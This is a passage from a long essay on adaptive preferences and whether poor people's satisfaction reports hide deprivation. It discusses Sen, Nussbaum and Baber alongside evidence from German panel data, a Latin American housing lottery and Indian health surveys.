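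The broader definition needs some care, because people who give up one route to a good life may still be pursuing it by another. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (2009), which discusses young people who had rejected higher education, distinguishes adaptation in the means of achieving well-being from adaptation in its ends. Suppose a school leaver decides university isn't for people like him and becomes an apprentice mechanic. If he still wants to master something difficult and earn a good living, he has only changed the means. It would be more worrying if he had stopped expecting to be good at anything. A survey that asked only whether he wanted to go to university couldn't distinguish the two cases.

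### Who draws up the list?

Sen and Nussbaum disagree about whether philosophers should write the list of capabilities. Nussbaum urged Sen as early as 1988 to adopt an objective account of human functioning. Clark reports that he declined because he wanted to leave room for different views of the good life and feared that a single list would be too specific. Sen prefers that people work out together, through public discussion, which capabilities matter to them.

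The people who take part in the discussion may themselves have adapted. LibreTexts notes that a group brought up to have low ambitions may leave a capability off its list because its members think it is unattainable. Sugden (2006), in *What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire*, finds a related tension in Sen's thought. Sen believes that freedom is an important part of well-being, but also that people's actual desires can be a poor guide to well-being. He therefore values the freedom to choose what one has reason to desire, and looks to a democratic process to help decide what that is. But this process can also give a majority the power to decide what other people have reason to desire.

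Sen could answer that discussion may undo adaptation. He says that social change sometimes consists of people having to face questions about their lives that they had left to tradition. Something like this happened in Andhra Pradesh, although a government programme began the process there. Discussion among villagers who all took the dirty water for granted might have achieved much less.

Clark tried a third approach and asked poor South Africans in a rural village and an urban township what makes a good life. He concluded that most people would probably endorse most of the capabilities that Sen and Nussbaum propose. But he also found that such accounts omit many things people have reason to value, and give too little weight to happiness, other valuable states of mind and material goods. The agreement is reassuring about the main capabilities on the list, since these people still wanted them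 despite being poor. Their answers are weaker evidence about what the list is missing, because people who have adapted to going without something might not think to mention it.

The dispute matters less for the cases in this section than it might seem. Sen won't endorse a complete list of valuable capabilities, but he repeatedly gives being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness and being able to read as examples. He needs them to show that a contented person can be deprived. So he and Nussbaum would agree that the malnourished women of Andhra Pradesh were deprived, and would be more likely to disagree about whether every society must provide for play.

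### Baber's objection

The philosopher H. E. Baber argues that Nussbaum's cases do not count against the view that welfare is getting what one prefers. She argues that the women in these cases put up with their conditions without preferring them, so a preference theory already implies that they are badly off.

Suppose that Vasanti would most like a safe home of her own, puts life with her husband second, and ranks destitution last. She can't get a safe home, so she stays with him. Her choice shows only that she prefers an abusive marriage to destitution. A preference theorist will say that she is doing badly because she can't have the life she most prefers, and he doesn't need a list of capabilities to say so. He also has a reason to want her situation to change. This answers Nussbaum's complaint that we can't criticize unjust institutions if we take people's preferences as they are.

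Baber also thinks that people who really have acquired a taste for bad conditions are typically better off if they get what they have come to like. If they are still badly off, she thinks it is because they can't get something that they, like us, would consider better.

She seems right about Vasanti, who thought the abuse was bad while she was living with it. She also seems right about the people Sen describes as having lost the courage to want things they still value. They would rank the better life higher if asked, and Sen comes close to making the same point in his charge about considered judgement.

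Jayamma is harder to classify. Baber's claim is about what the women would prefer if they had other options and knew about them. Jayamma might well have preferred equal pay in those circumstances, but as far as we know she didn't actually want it. To count her as badly off, Baber has to appeal to preferences she would have had. The same is true of the women of Andhra Pradesh, who wanted clean water only after they learned what dirty water was doing to them. This may be a good theory of welfare, but purchase records and life satisfaction scores don't reveal such hypothetical preferences. Baber can therefore defend preference theory in these cases, but not the measures that economists and statisticians use.

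A better reply to Baber concerns people who prefer their own deprivation. A wife might know that she could eat as well as her husband, but think it right that he should eat more. She would refuse larger meals, so she isn't just resigned to smaller ones. New options and better information wouldn't change her mind. A preference theorist must either accept that the smaller meals are better for her or explain why this preference doesn't count.

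The philosopher Serene Khader, whom LibreTexts quotes, calls a person's preference adaptive if it conflicts with her basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we don't think she would have formed it in better ones. The wife's preference plausibly meets all three criteria. But a preference theorist can't use this definition without accepting a standard of flourishing that is independent of what people prefer, and the main attraction of his theory was that it avoided such a standard.

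Baber could respond that the wife's preference is about what is proper, not what is good for her, so it shouldn't count towards her welfare. The distinction between well-being and agency partly supports this. But if we set that preference aside, she may have no other preference about her own meals, and we then couldn't use the theory to judge whether she eats enough.

This reply doesn't apply to Vasanti. It would apply to the women of Andhra Pradesh only if they had refused clean water even after learning the facts, and they evidently didn't refuse it. It would apply to Jayamma if she thought it fair that men earned more, but Nussbaum describes her as seeing her wages as simply how things were, which fits resignation at least as well as approval.

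## Do people get used to poverty?

Sen's contented poor man is imaginary, and Nussbaum relies on conversations with a small number of women. Neither shows how often people adapt to poverty, or how completely. If Sen is right about how people respond to long-standing hardship, surveys should find many people who are satisfied with their lives although they lack things such as food, health, schooling or freedom. We might also expect people who become poor to regain their old satisfaction while they are still poor.

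Asking people only once can't show whether they regain the satisfaction they lost when they became poor. Suppose Anna is cheerful and rates her life 8 out of 10 until she loses much of her income, and 7.8 afterwards. Bernd is gloomy, has never been poor and always answers 6. Someone who interviewed them both after Anna's loss would find Anna, the poorer of the two, 1.8 points more satisfied. Someone who had followed Anna over time would find that poverty lowered her rating by 0.2 points, and could ask her again each year to see whether she recovered.

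### Falling into poverty

Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, followed 53,867 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012, using a survey that interviews the same people every year. (This is the economist Andrew Clark, not the David Clark who interviewed poor South Africans.) They counted people as poor in any year when their household income, adjusted for the size of the household, was below 60% of the national median. Their statistical model gives each person a constant of her own:

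life satisfaction = personal constant + year effect + β × (other circumstances) + θ × (poverty) + error

The constant accounts for whatever stays the same about a person, including her temperament and how she uses the scale. θ measures how much less satisfied the same person is in years when she is poor. For someone just below the poverty line, the difference was 0.138 points on the 0-to-10 scale. For someone with half that income, it was 0.352 points, about as much as satisfaction fell when people separated from a spouse.

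To test for adaptation, the researchers compared people's satisfaction before a spell of poverty with their satisfaction after they had been poor for different lengths of time. They used 8,115 spells that began during the observation period.

| Time in poverty | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | −0.225 | −0.142 | −0.291 |
| 1–2 years | −0.247 | −0.277 | −0.227 |
| 2–3 years | −0.218 | −0.172 | −0.252 |
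| 3–4 years | −0.247 | −0.283 | −0.216 |
| 4–5 years | −0.271 | −0.208 | −0.305 |
| Over 5 years | −0.207 | −0.313 | −0.128 |

If people got used to poverty, these figures would shrink towards zero from top to bottom. For the whole sample, they barely change. Women partly recover after five years, but fewer than 300 of their roughly 4,600 spells in poverty lasted that long. The recovery comes from women who were at least 60 when they became poor, and it may have more to do with widowhood than with getting used to poverty.

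The pattern stayed the same when the researchers took into account the depth of poverty, which could hide adaptation if people sank deeper while adapting. It also stayed the same when they left out short spells, since people who escape quickly may be more resilient. Job loss doesn't explain the result either, although earlier research had found that people don't get used to unemployment. Fewer than one spell in ten began with a job loss, and people who had lost a job recovered more than the others, probably because some found work again while they were still poor.

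A lasting loss can still be small, however. The average answer in the whole sample was 7.0, so someone who started there and lost 0.2 points would still rate her life at 6.8 while poor. If nine people in ten didn't mind poverty and the tenth lost 2 points, the average loss would also be 0.2. So the study gives good evidence that poor Germans don't generally recover, but it doesn't rule out that many of them are content.

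### Moving into a better house

The best experimental evidence concerns people whose conditions improved. TECHO, a Latin American charity, builds basic houses for the families with the worst dwellings in the poorest slums. Each house has a raised floor of 18 square metres, insulated walls and a tin roof, but no bathroom, kitchen or running water. It costs less than $1,000, and the family pays a tenth of that. TECHO couldn't afford a house for every eligible family, so it held a lottery within each settlement. *The Half-Life of Happiness* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2015) compares the winners with the losers.

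The study covered 2,373 households in 74 settlements in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. TECHO built houses in some settlements earlier than in others, but interviewers visited all the settlements in a country at the same time. The winners had received their houses about 24 months before the interviews in the early settlements and about 16 months before in the late ones. The table gives the percentage of people who were "satisfied" or "very satisfied" with each item.

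| Satisfied with | Losers | Winners after 16 months | Winners after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family's quality of life in the house | 53 | 73 | 61 |
| Floor | 37 | 57 | 52 |
| Walls | 30 | 59 | 43 |
| Roof | 32 | 61 | 49 |
| Protection from rain | 29 | 54 | 42 |

After 16 months, winners were 20 percentage points more likely than losers to be satisfied with their family's quality of life. After 24 months the difference was 8 points, so 60% of the gain had gone. These figures count every lottery winner, including the 15% or so who couldn't pay their share and never got a house, so the gain for families who moved in was probably a little larger. Interviewers who recorded the state of the houses' floors, walls and roofs found only weak signs of deterioration.

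The evidence for the first gain is strong because the lottery made winners and losers alike on average, but the evidence that it faded is weaker. Nobody interviewed the same winners at both 16 and 24 months, so the fade is a difference between settlements. The lottery didn't decide which settlements got their houses first; TECHO started where its volunteers had first finished listing the eligible families. That order seems unlikely to have biased the comparison, since 27% of people in both groups of settlements were satisfied with their quality of life before any building began. The fade was statistically significant only in Mexico, though it was almost as large in El Salvador. The researchers also counted 84 missing answers from losing families in El Salvador as satisfied. Without those answers, the early gain is 26 points instead of 20, but the proportion that fades is about the same.

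In the published version of the paper, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018) estimate that the gain shrinks by 20% a month and forecast that none will be left after 28 months. Both figures depend heavily on their model. If the gain had shrunk at a steady rate from 20 points to 8 over eight months, the rate would be about 11% a month, and 5 points would remain after 28 months.

Before the lottery, only about a quarter of these families were satisfied with their quality of life, and only 16% with their walls. They lived in dwellings of cardboard, tin and plastic, and many had done so for years. Whatever adaptation had taken place, it hadn't made most of them content, which also matters for Sen's argument. Satisfaction among the losers later rose to 53% although they got no house, and without a comparison group we might have credited that rise to the houses.

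### Wanting what the neighbours have

*Aspiration Adaptation in Resource-Constrained Environments* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2018) examined whether seeing what their neighbours had won made the losers want better housing. At the start, only about 10% of household heads hoped to improve their homes. After 16 months, losers were 56% more likely than winners to hope for an upgrade. Eight months later this difference had disappeared, and the losers had not invested any more in their houses.

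The winners' aspirations stayed level throughout, so the change came from the losers, whose hopes rose and then fell. To be sure that the neighbours' houses raised the losers' hopes, we would need to compare them with families in slums without any winners. The effect appeared mainly in urban slums, where families were less poor to begin with. The researchers suggest that the gap between a rural family's home and a new TECHO house was so wide that the family never hoped to close it.

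This resembles Elster's fox more closely than anything in Nussbaum's interviews. People wanted something, couldn't get it, and stopped wanting it. In a summary for VoxDev (2018), the researchers explain the change much as Elster would, as a way to reduce frustration. But they didn't test whether it was unconscious, and a family that found it couldn't afford a new roof might have deliberately dropped the idea.

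The losers had hoped for a house, and they may have been disappointed at 16 months but over it by 24. If so, the gap in satisfaction between them and the winners would have shrunk even if the winners were as pleased with their houses as before. Some of the apparent adaptation to a better house may therefore be the losers getting over their disappointment.

### People who have long been poor

Sen and Nussbaum were mostly concerned with people who had been poor for a long time. Biswas-Diener and Diener (2001), in *Making the Best of a Bad Situation*, interviewed 83 such people in Calcutta. Some lived in slum housing, some were sex workers living in brothels, and some slept on the streets. On average, they were slightly dissatisfied with their lives as a whole but satisfied with particular parts of them.

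The blog post *Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta* (2012) quotes satisfaction scores from the book *Authentic Happiness*, on a scale from 1 to 3. The poor people averaged 1.93 for life as a whole, compared with 2.43 for students at Calcutta University. The poor people's scores for specific parts of life were higher, at 2.50 for family, 2.40 for friends and 2.55 for food. The lowest of these specific scores, 2.12 for income, was still just above the midpoint.

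It isn't clear how much of this is adaptation. Someone with loving children and loyal friends has good reason to be satisfied with them, however little money she has, and Biswas-Diener and Diener think that close relationships may explain much of what they found. The score for food is more suspicious, but we would need to know what these people ate before calling it contented deprivation. Nobody had interviewed them in better times, either. Biswas-Diener warns against concluding too much in *It's Bliss In Belgachia*, his popular account of the research, where he writes that romantic notions of the "noble poor" are not entirely accurate.

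*The Subjective Well-Being of the Homeless, and Lessons for Happiness*, a later study of 186 homeless people by Biswas-Diener and Diener, found that average life satisfaction was positive among pavement dwellers in Calcutta but slightly negative among homeless people in California and Oregon. The Americans may have compared themselves with richer neighbours. They may also have been lonelier, in which case their lower scores would reflect a real difference in their lives.

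The economist Carol Graham reports that people in Afghanistan are as happy as Latin Americans, and that Kenyans are more satisfied with their health systems than Americans are with theirs. Graham (2009), in *Why Societies Stay Stuck in Bad Equilibrium*, also describes "happy peasants and frustrated achievers", a pattern that she and Stefano Pettinato first found in Peru and Russia. Some very poor people there reported high satisfaction, while upwardly mobile people who were much better off were frustrated.

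Graham accepts that richer people are on average happier than poorer people in the same country, and that extreme poverty is very bad for happiness. This fits the correlation between national income and life satisfaction that Kahneman cites. The happy peasants are exceptions. She suggests that they may have adapted by lowering their expectations, or may just be cheerful by nature.

Frustration may also drive people to escape poverty. Suppose ten people in a village are equally poor, and the four most discontented move to the city and prosper. A survey would then find contented people in the village and discontented people with good incomes in the city, although nobody's attitude had changed.

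In remarks quoted in the World Bank's *Is happiness an obstacle to economic progress?*, Graham worries that adaptation could lead to "collective tolerance of a very bad equilibrium", since people who are satisfied with poor health care have little reason to demand better. The TECHO losers show that discontent isn't enough to improve people's lives, because they wanted better houses for a time but couldn't pay for them. The women of Andhra Pradesh had more success, perhaps because washing and petitioning cost them little.

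A survey in Benin, in West Africa, asked respondents in 17,511 households which of 26 items, from drinking water to a yearly holiday, were essential for a decent standard of living. Nandy and Pomati (2014), in *Applying the Consensual Method of Estimating Poverty in a Low Income African Setting*, found that people who lacked four or more of the items that most respondents considered essential were about 10% more likely to call such items essential than people who lacked none. This is the opposite of what we would expect if poor people lowered their standards.

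This result supports Sen's claim that people without hope can still value what they lack, and Baber's claim that such people don't prefer their deprivation. A woman can call schooling essential without expecting her daughter to get any. But Nandy and Pomati counted a person as lacking something only if she said her need for it was "not at all satisfied". Someone who had grown used to living without electricity might say that her need was satisfied and that electricity wasn't essential. The survey would then record her as a person with low standards who lacked nothing, which would help produce the pattern they found.

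### Losses, gains and lifelong poverty

People may adapt less to losses than to gains, which would explain why the German and Latin American results differ. The Germans stayed dissatisfied for years after a loss, while the slum families apparently lost most of the satisfaction they had gained within months. Tania Burchardt's British study, which Nandy and Pomati review, found the same asymmetry. Over the longer term, people whose incomes had fallen were less satisfied than people whose incomes had stayed constant, but people whose incomes had risen were no more satisfied. The Swiss data on aspirations were consistent with this pattern.

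The equation from the first section can represent this if aspirations rise more easily than they fall. If someone's conditions are at 5 and her aspirations are at 4, her satisfaction is 1. If her conditions improve to 7 and her aspirations then rise to 6, her satisfaction returns to 1. If her conditions instead fall to 3 and her aspirations fall only to 3.5, her satisfaction drops to −0.5 and stays there.

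Clark and colleagues report that Rafael Di Tella and colleagues, using the same German survey, found that people adapted completely to changes in income within four years. The asymmetry may also explain this result, because Di Tella's study covered every change in income, up or down, and only a small minority were falls into poverty.

Adaptation to gains creates a problem for satisfaction measures that Sen's examples don't show. An official who judged the TECHO houses by satisfaction after 24 months would find less than half the benefit she would have found after 16, though the roofs kept out nearly as much rain. She might then choose wrongly between houses and another programme, even if none of the families had ever been content with their old homes.

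We can't learn much from this about people who have been poor all their lives. The German researchers had to leave out anyone who was already poor when first interviewed, because they couldn't tell how long the poverty had lasted. Including these people wouldn't have helped. If Jayamma had joined the survey at twenty and stayed poor, her personal constant would have reflected both her resignation and her temperament. Researchers can use this method to separate adaptation from personality only if they observe a person before and after a change, and they can't observe someone born into poverty before that poverty began.

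The researchers compared people by their fathers' education, a rough guide to whether they grew up poor, and found no adaptation in any group. But Björn Halleröd's Swedish research, which Nandy and Pomati also review, found that the longer people's money troubles lasted, the more they adjusted their aspirations. He called his evidence that people on low incomes were content with less "admittedly weak". Sen and Nussbaum's premise is therefore least well tested for the people they were most concerned about.

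The Calcutta interviews suggest that people can also be satisfied with the parts of their lives and dissatisfied with the whole. A woman may be pleased with her friends and her meals and still think her life has gone badly because she sleeps on a pavement. The TECHO question was about the family's quality of life in that particular house, which falls between a part of life and the whole. A family could have stopped thinking much about the house and still been just as glad overall that they had moved. In Germany, by contrast, poor people were less satisfied with their lives and with their health, jobs, homes and incomes, and they didn't get used to poverty in any of these respects.

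## Can a favourable answer hide a bad condition?

If someone rates her life 7 out of 10, we have nothing to check the number against. Health is easier to study, because researchers can compare what people say about their health with death rates, hospital stays and medical tests. If sick people say they are healthy, we have reason to worry about satisfaction scores too. Sen relied on two such cases from India.

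### Widows and widowers in 1944

In 1944, the year after a great famine in Bengal, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed the village of Singur, near Calcutta. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) describes it as the country's first public health survey. Sen drew attention to the fact that nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one in forty of the widows did.

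Since Indian women often got less food and medical care than men, Sen didn't believe that the widows were really so much healthier. He thought they had come to accept poor health as normal.

The Singur result has other possible explanations. Fit widowers may have found it easier to remarry, which would leave the sicker men in the group. Some widows may have felt ill but preferred not to tell a stranger, or someone else in the household may have answered for them. Dilip (2007), in *Age-Specific Analysis of Reported Morbidity in Kerala, India*, found that 28% of people who answered for themselves were reported as ill, compared with 20% of people whose relatives answered for them. That difference is far too small to explain the Singur result alone, but several such differences together might explain some of it. The widows' answers are therefore striking but not conclusive evidence that people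 adapt to illness.

### Kerala and Bihar

Sen (2002), in *Health*, also compares two Indian states: Kerala, in the south, and Bihar, one of the country's poorest. People in Kerala were the most literate in India and lived the longest, with a life expectancy of about 74 years, but they also reported the most illness, by a wide margin. People in Bihar lived much shorter lives, had very poor schools and clinics, and reported the least illness. When Sen compared the same diseases, Americans reported even more illness than Keralites. Taken at face value, these answers would mean that Bihar was healthier than Kerala, and Kerala healthier than the United States.

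Dilip analysed a 2004 national survey that gives an idea of the size of the gap. Interviewers asked whether each household member had been ill in the previous 15 days. Dilip called an illness chronic if it had lasted more than 30 days and acute otherwise.

| | Kerala | All India | Bihar |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reported ill | 25% | 9% | 5% |
| Chronic illnesses, as a share of all illnesses | 43% | 35% | 21% |
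| Median length of an acute illness | 7 days | 6 days | 5 days |
| Median length of a chronic illness | 730 days | 365 days | 90 days |

Sen's explanation is that people need some education and contact with doctors to recognize their illnesses. Someone who has never heard that a condition is treatable may consider it a natural part of life. In an earlier lecture, which Srinivasan and colleagues quote, he said that regular use of medical services makes people less ill and more aware of the illnesses they have. A villager who doesn't know his cough is treatable resembles the women of Andhra Pradesh more than Elster's fox, because he has never wanted the treatment.

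Kerala's older population seems to explain little of the gap in reported illness between Kerala and Bihar. Old people are ill more often, and in Dilip's data 58% of Keralites aged 60 or over were reported ill, compared with 16% of adolescents. If 11% of Keralites are over 60, and 58% of them and 21% of everyone else are reported ill, the overall rate is about 25%, as in the survey. If only 7% were over 60 and nothing else changed, the rate would fall by about 1.5 percentage points, whereas the gap between Kerala and Bihar is 20 points. Dilip also found that the rate in Kerala was several times as high as in Bihar in every ten-year age group.

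A better version of the objection concerns survival. Dilip (2002), in *Understanding levels of morbidity and hospitalization in Kerala, India*, complains that people who explain Kerala's figures by perception overlook how far deaths among the young have fallen. If doctors save a man who would otherwise have died of heart disease at forty, he may live for another thirty years with a weak heart. Kerala then has a lower death rate and more illness. People in Kerala may therefore live longer and also spend more of their lives ill, so low mortality doesn't prove that they are exaggerating.

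Dilip thinks the length of the illnesses is evidence that Keralites are not just more health-conscious. If that were the only difference, they should report many trivial complaints that pass quickly, and their typical illness should be shorter than elsewhere, but it is longer. This is a good argument about acute illnesses, although the difference is only a day or two. It is weaker for chronic ones, because people who are diagnosed early will also report having had the disease for longer.

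The reported rate in Kerala also depends on how interviewers collect the answers. The 1995–96 survey recorded only 11% of Keralites as ill over a 15-day period, less than half the figure for 2004. People's health is unlikely to have deteriorated so quickly. In the earlier survey, the head of the household usually answered for everyone, whereas in 2004 many people answered for themselves. Reported illness rose elsewhere too, and *Emerging trends and patterns of self-reported morbidity in India* puts the national rate in 2014 at twice that of 1995.

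The order of the states has changed much less than the rates. Srinivasan and colleagues reviewed national surveys from 1953–54 to 2014 and found that Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Punjab were consistently above the national average, while Bihar, Assam, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh were consistently below it. This order held even though the definition of illness changed. Interviewers in the 1950s counted people as ill if, for example, they had spent a day in bed or couldn't carry on with their normal activities. Later interviewers counted anyone who felt unwell. If Keralites were only quicker to call a slight discomfort an illness, their lead should have been smaller under the older definition. But staying in bed also depends on being able to afford it, and a labourer in Bihar who would lose a day's wages might go to work with a fever.

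### Do disadvantaged people under-report illness?

Many researchers took Sen's argument to imply that poor and uneducated people generally fail to notice or report their illnesses. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, using three large Indian surveys conducted between 1995 and 2004. They reasoned that if disadvantaged people didn't perceive their illnesses, people with no schooling should report no more illness than educated people.

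They found the opposite. People with no schooling were more likely to report an illness of any kind, a recent sickness, and poor health overall. Their odds of reporting an illness of any kind were 1.49 times those of the most educated, so if 20% of the most educated people reported one, about 27% of people with no schooling would. Srinivasan and colleagues ran a similar test on the 2014 survey and also found that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness.

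These results refute the claim that disadvantaged people under-report illness enough to hide their worse health, but they don't rule out a smaller amount of under-reporting. Suppose that 40% of people with no schooling are ill and three-quarters of them say so, while 20% of graduates are ill and all of them say so. A survey would then find illness among 30% of people with no schooling and 20% of graduates. It would correctly show that people with no schooling are ill more often, but the gap would be 10 percentage points instead of 20.

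The results are also compatible with Sen's comparison of states. For example, 30% of people with no schooling and 24% of educated people might report an illness in Kerala, compared with 6% and 4% in Bihar. People with no schooling would then report more illness than educated people in both states, but both groups would report far more in Kerala than in Bihar. Sen explained the difference between states by the schools and clinics they provide, which can affect everyone in a state, including people who never went to school.

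Education and money don't have the same effect on the answers. In Kerala in 1995–96, 13.2% of people in the quarter of households that spent most per head were reported ill, compared with 10.1% in the quarter that spent least. Dilip found that this difference came entirely from chronic illnesses. Rich and poor had the same rate of acute illnesses, such as colds and fevers, which suggests that richer people weren't just quicker to complain. They may have had more diabetes and heart disease because of how they lived, or they may have been better able to pay a doctor to diagnose these conditions.

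A more direct approach is to ask people about their health and then examine them. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's reports with the results of diagnostic tests on the same people. Substantially more people had high blood pressure or lung disease than reported it, so a favourable answer can hide a bad condition. But this need not involve adaptation. High blood pressure often causes no symptoms, so people can have it without having got used to anything. Adaptation is a more plausible explanation for unreported lung disease, because a woman who has cooked over a smoky fire for decades may feel breathless every day and assume that everyone her age does.

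In *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (2010), Chen and Mahal examined whether people in the same physical condition rate their health differently. They used a 1995–96 survey that included about 34,000 people aged 60 or over, and compared those with similar disabilities, chronic diseases and hospital stays. The region where a woman lived affected how she rated her health, which fits Sen's view that people's surroundings matter. Within a region, however, they found little evidence that people used the rating scale differently depending on their sex or education.

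This seems to count against Sen's interpretation of the Singur widows, but the method can't detect the simplest kind of difference in how men and women rate their health. If every woman were slightly more willing than a man in the same condition to call her health good, by the same amount at each step of the scale, Chen and Mahal couldn't distinguish this from women being healthier. They could detect only less regular differences, such as women being reluctant to choose the worst answer but using the others as men do.

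People's ratings of their own health are still useful. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites a well-known review in which these ratings usually improved predictions of who would die, even when researchers had other health information. A person may notice that she is getting weaker before a doctor can say why.

Sen's warning is therefore best supported for comparisons between places with very different schools and clinics. A health minister who sent doctors wherever people reported the most illness would send them to Kerala and neglect Bihar, and that would probably be a mistake even if Keralites are sicker than their death rates suggest. Much less evidence supports the view that disadvantaged people generally report good health when they are ill.

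### Anchoring vignettes

A medical exam can't check how satisfied someone is with her life, but we can test whether people use an answer scale in the same way by asking them all to rate the same thing. In an anchoring vignette, an interviewer briefly describes an imaginary person and asks respondents to rate that person's situation on the scale they use for their own. Because everyone hears the same description, differences in the ratings should reflect how people use the scale.

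Bago d'Uva, van Doorslaer and colleagues (2007), in *Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement of Health Disparities?*, used vignettes from World Health Organisation surveys in Indonesia, three Chinese provinces and the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. One vignette described a person who can walk up to 200 metres without help but then has chest pains and gets breathless. Among Indonesians, 36% called this a severe problem with moving around, almost 35% a moderate one, almost 19% a mild one and 7% no problem at all. People who rate a stranger's mobility this differently presumably also differ in how they rate their own.

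The statistical model behind the method assumes that each person has some true level of health H and a set of thresholds that divide it into answers. She gives answer k when

threshold(k − 1) ≤ H < threshold(k)

If she says her difficulty is only mild, she may be in good health or have unusual thresholds, and we can't tell which from that answer alone. But the vignette holds H fixed, so we can use her answer about the imaginary person to estimate her thresholds.

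An invented example shows how we could use this to correct an answer about life satisfaction. Asha rates her own life 6 out of 10. An interviewer then describes Meera, who is often hungry and walks two hours a day for water, and Latha, who has a sound house, enough food and a steady wage. Most people rate Meera's life 2 and Latha's 8, but Asha rates them 5 and 9. Her rating of her own life is a quarter of the way from Meera's to Latha's:

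(6 − 5) / (9 − 5) = 0.25

A quarter of the way from 2 to 8 on the scale that most people use is

2 + 0.25 × (8 − 2) = 3.5

So Asha's 6 corresponds to other people's 3.5. A neighbour who uses the scale as most people do and rates her life 5 would look less satisfied than Asha before the correction and more satisfied after it.

The correction depends on Asha using the same scale for herself as for Meera and Latha, but people may judge a stranger's life more kindly or more harshly than their own. She must also picture roughly the same lives as everyone else when she hears the descriptions. The calculation also treats the steps between her answers as equal, which is why researchers often prefer to estimate the thresholds from many people's ratings.

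When Bago d'Uva and colleagues applied such corrections to health, they firmly rejected the hypothesis that everyone used the scale alike, but the overall picture didn't change much. The estimated gap in health between rich and poor tended to grow, as Sen would expect if poor people describe their health too favourably. Contrary to what he would expect, the gap between more and less educated people shrank slightly in Indonesia and India. Differences in how people use the scale can be larger between countries. In research that Bago d'Uva and colleagues cite, Arie Kapteyn and others used vignettes to compare how many people in the Netherlands and the United States said a health problem limited their work, and found that about half of the difference was due to how people answered.

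Vignettes are harder to interpret when people rate their lives than when they rate their health. A person's standards affect how satisfied she is, but not how far she can walk. Asha may have given Meera's hard life a 5 because she expects so little that it seems acceptable. In that case she is using the scale normally and really is fairly satisfied with her own life. Correcting her 6 to 3.5 would remove the effect of her low aspirations and give an estimate of how other people would rate her life. Sen might find this number more useful than the original. Someone who believes that welfare is life satisfaction should object that we have replaced Asha's judgement with the majority's.

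### Asking people to re-rate their past

Vignettes can show that two people use a scale differently. To find out whether one person's use of it has changed, we can ask her to rate the same period of her life twice. Suppose the woman who draws foul water from the village well rated her life 4 last year and 6 now. We ask her to rate last year's life again, using the scale as she understands it today. If she says 4, she thinks her life has improved by two points. If she says 6, she sees no improvement, and her score rose because she now uses the scale differently.

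Such a test is cheap, but it relies on her memory. She may have forgotten how bad last year was, or assume things have improved because people have been trying to help her. If she remembers her old answer, she may also repeat it to seem consistent. An interviewer can at least check her memory of the year by asking about particular facts, such as how often she was ill or went without food.

Like the vignettes, this test has difficulty separating lowered aspirations from a changed use of the scale. If the woman has given up hope of clean water, she may now judge last year's life by her lower standard too, and rate it a 6. She would give the same answer if she had only changed what she means by a 6. To tell these cases apart, we would need to ask what she wants or see whether she would use a clean tap.

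The same uncertainty affects the evidence on adaptation to better housing. Some TECHO families may have been as pleased with their houses after 24 months as after 16, but may have come to reserve "very satisfied" for houses with a bathroom. A vignette about a family in a similar house could have helped test this.

### A changed answer or a changed life

Hedonists, desire theorists and Sen should all agree that a pure scale shift leaves the woman at the well no better off. The higher score is a measurement error, and a better survey could in principle correct it.

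If the water really has stopped bothering her, hedonists and Sen will disagree about whether she is better off. Vignettes can't settle this dispute over how much her feelings matter, because both sides already agree about how she feels.

Illness shows why it is worth finding out which change has occurred. In the lecture that Srinivasan and colleagues quote, Sen points out that a headache or nausea is partly a matter of how the person feels, so it is hard not to give priority to her own account. If a widow in Singur had stopped feeling pain in her joints, she would have been less ill. If she still felt the pain but no longer thought it worth mentioning, she would have reported better health without being any better. And if she was anaemic without knowing it, a doctor would have had good reason to treat her whatever she said.

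## When is contentment a sign of harm, and when is it a reasonable adjustment?

Even if we have ruled out a scale shift and someone really does want less than she used to, that doesn't show that anything is wrong. Many children want to fly or to be the best basketball player in the world, and nearly all of them get over it. Nussbaum thinks this is often a good thing, even if they never notice the change. Buddhist teachers trace suffering to craving, and Stoic and Epicurean philosophers in ancient Greece and Rome advised people not to want what they were unlikely to get. A critic of satisfaction-based measures therefore needs a way to tell harmful contentment from the ordinary kind.

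### The ancient case for wanting less

Breakey defends the ancient advice under the name "Hellenistic adaptation". A person adapts in this way when she drops a desire because it is unlikely to succeed or too burdensome to pursue, and so isn't making her happy. For example, a man might still hope to win back a woman who left him years ago. He is disappointed every time he calls her, and between calls he worries about things he can't control, such as whether she has met someone else. The longing itself hurts, as Epicurus thought some desires do until we satisfy them. It also interferes with his other desires, since he turns down people who might have made him happy. He would be better off without the hope, whether he gets rid of it through a careful plan or just by burning her photographs and making himself leave the house.

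Elster objected that the fox's new preference isn't autonomous. Breakey replies that people often half know what they are doing when they tell themselves to make the best of things, so the line between character planning and unconscious adaptation isn't sharp. He adds that giving up a desire can make a person more independent. The Stoic Epictetus wrote that whoever can grant or refuse what we want is our master, so anyone who wishes to be free should want nothing that depends on other people.

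Epictetus's advice justifies too much, however, because it applies to food and liberty as well as to lost love. A slave who stops wanting his freedom no longer has to fear that his master will refuse it, but he is still a slave. Breakey's partial answer is that people can't adapt to everything. When they have no control over their lives, they may sink into unhappy resignation instead of acquiring new desires. He quotes the happiness researcher Ruut Veenhoven, who says that needs "mark the limits of human adaptability". This would give us an objective standard without a philosopher's list. But the limits of adaptability can't be the whole standard, because the malnourished women of Andhra Pradesh apparently felt no anger about their condition even though they needed food.

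Like Baber, Breakey doubts that many of the women Sen and Nussbaum discuss came to prefer their conditions, and thinks they were resigned to them. Vasanti, for example, may have learned from experience that nothing she did would help, or from other people that her happiness didn't count. Resigned people are unhappy, so they should report low satisfaction. A satisfaction measure would therefore miss deprivation only among people who really are content.

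### Contented disabled people

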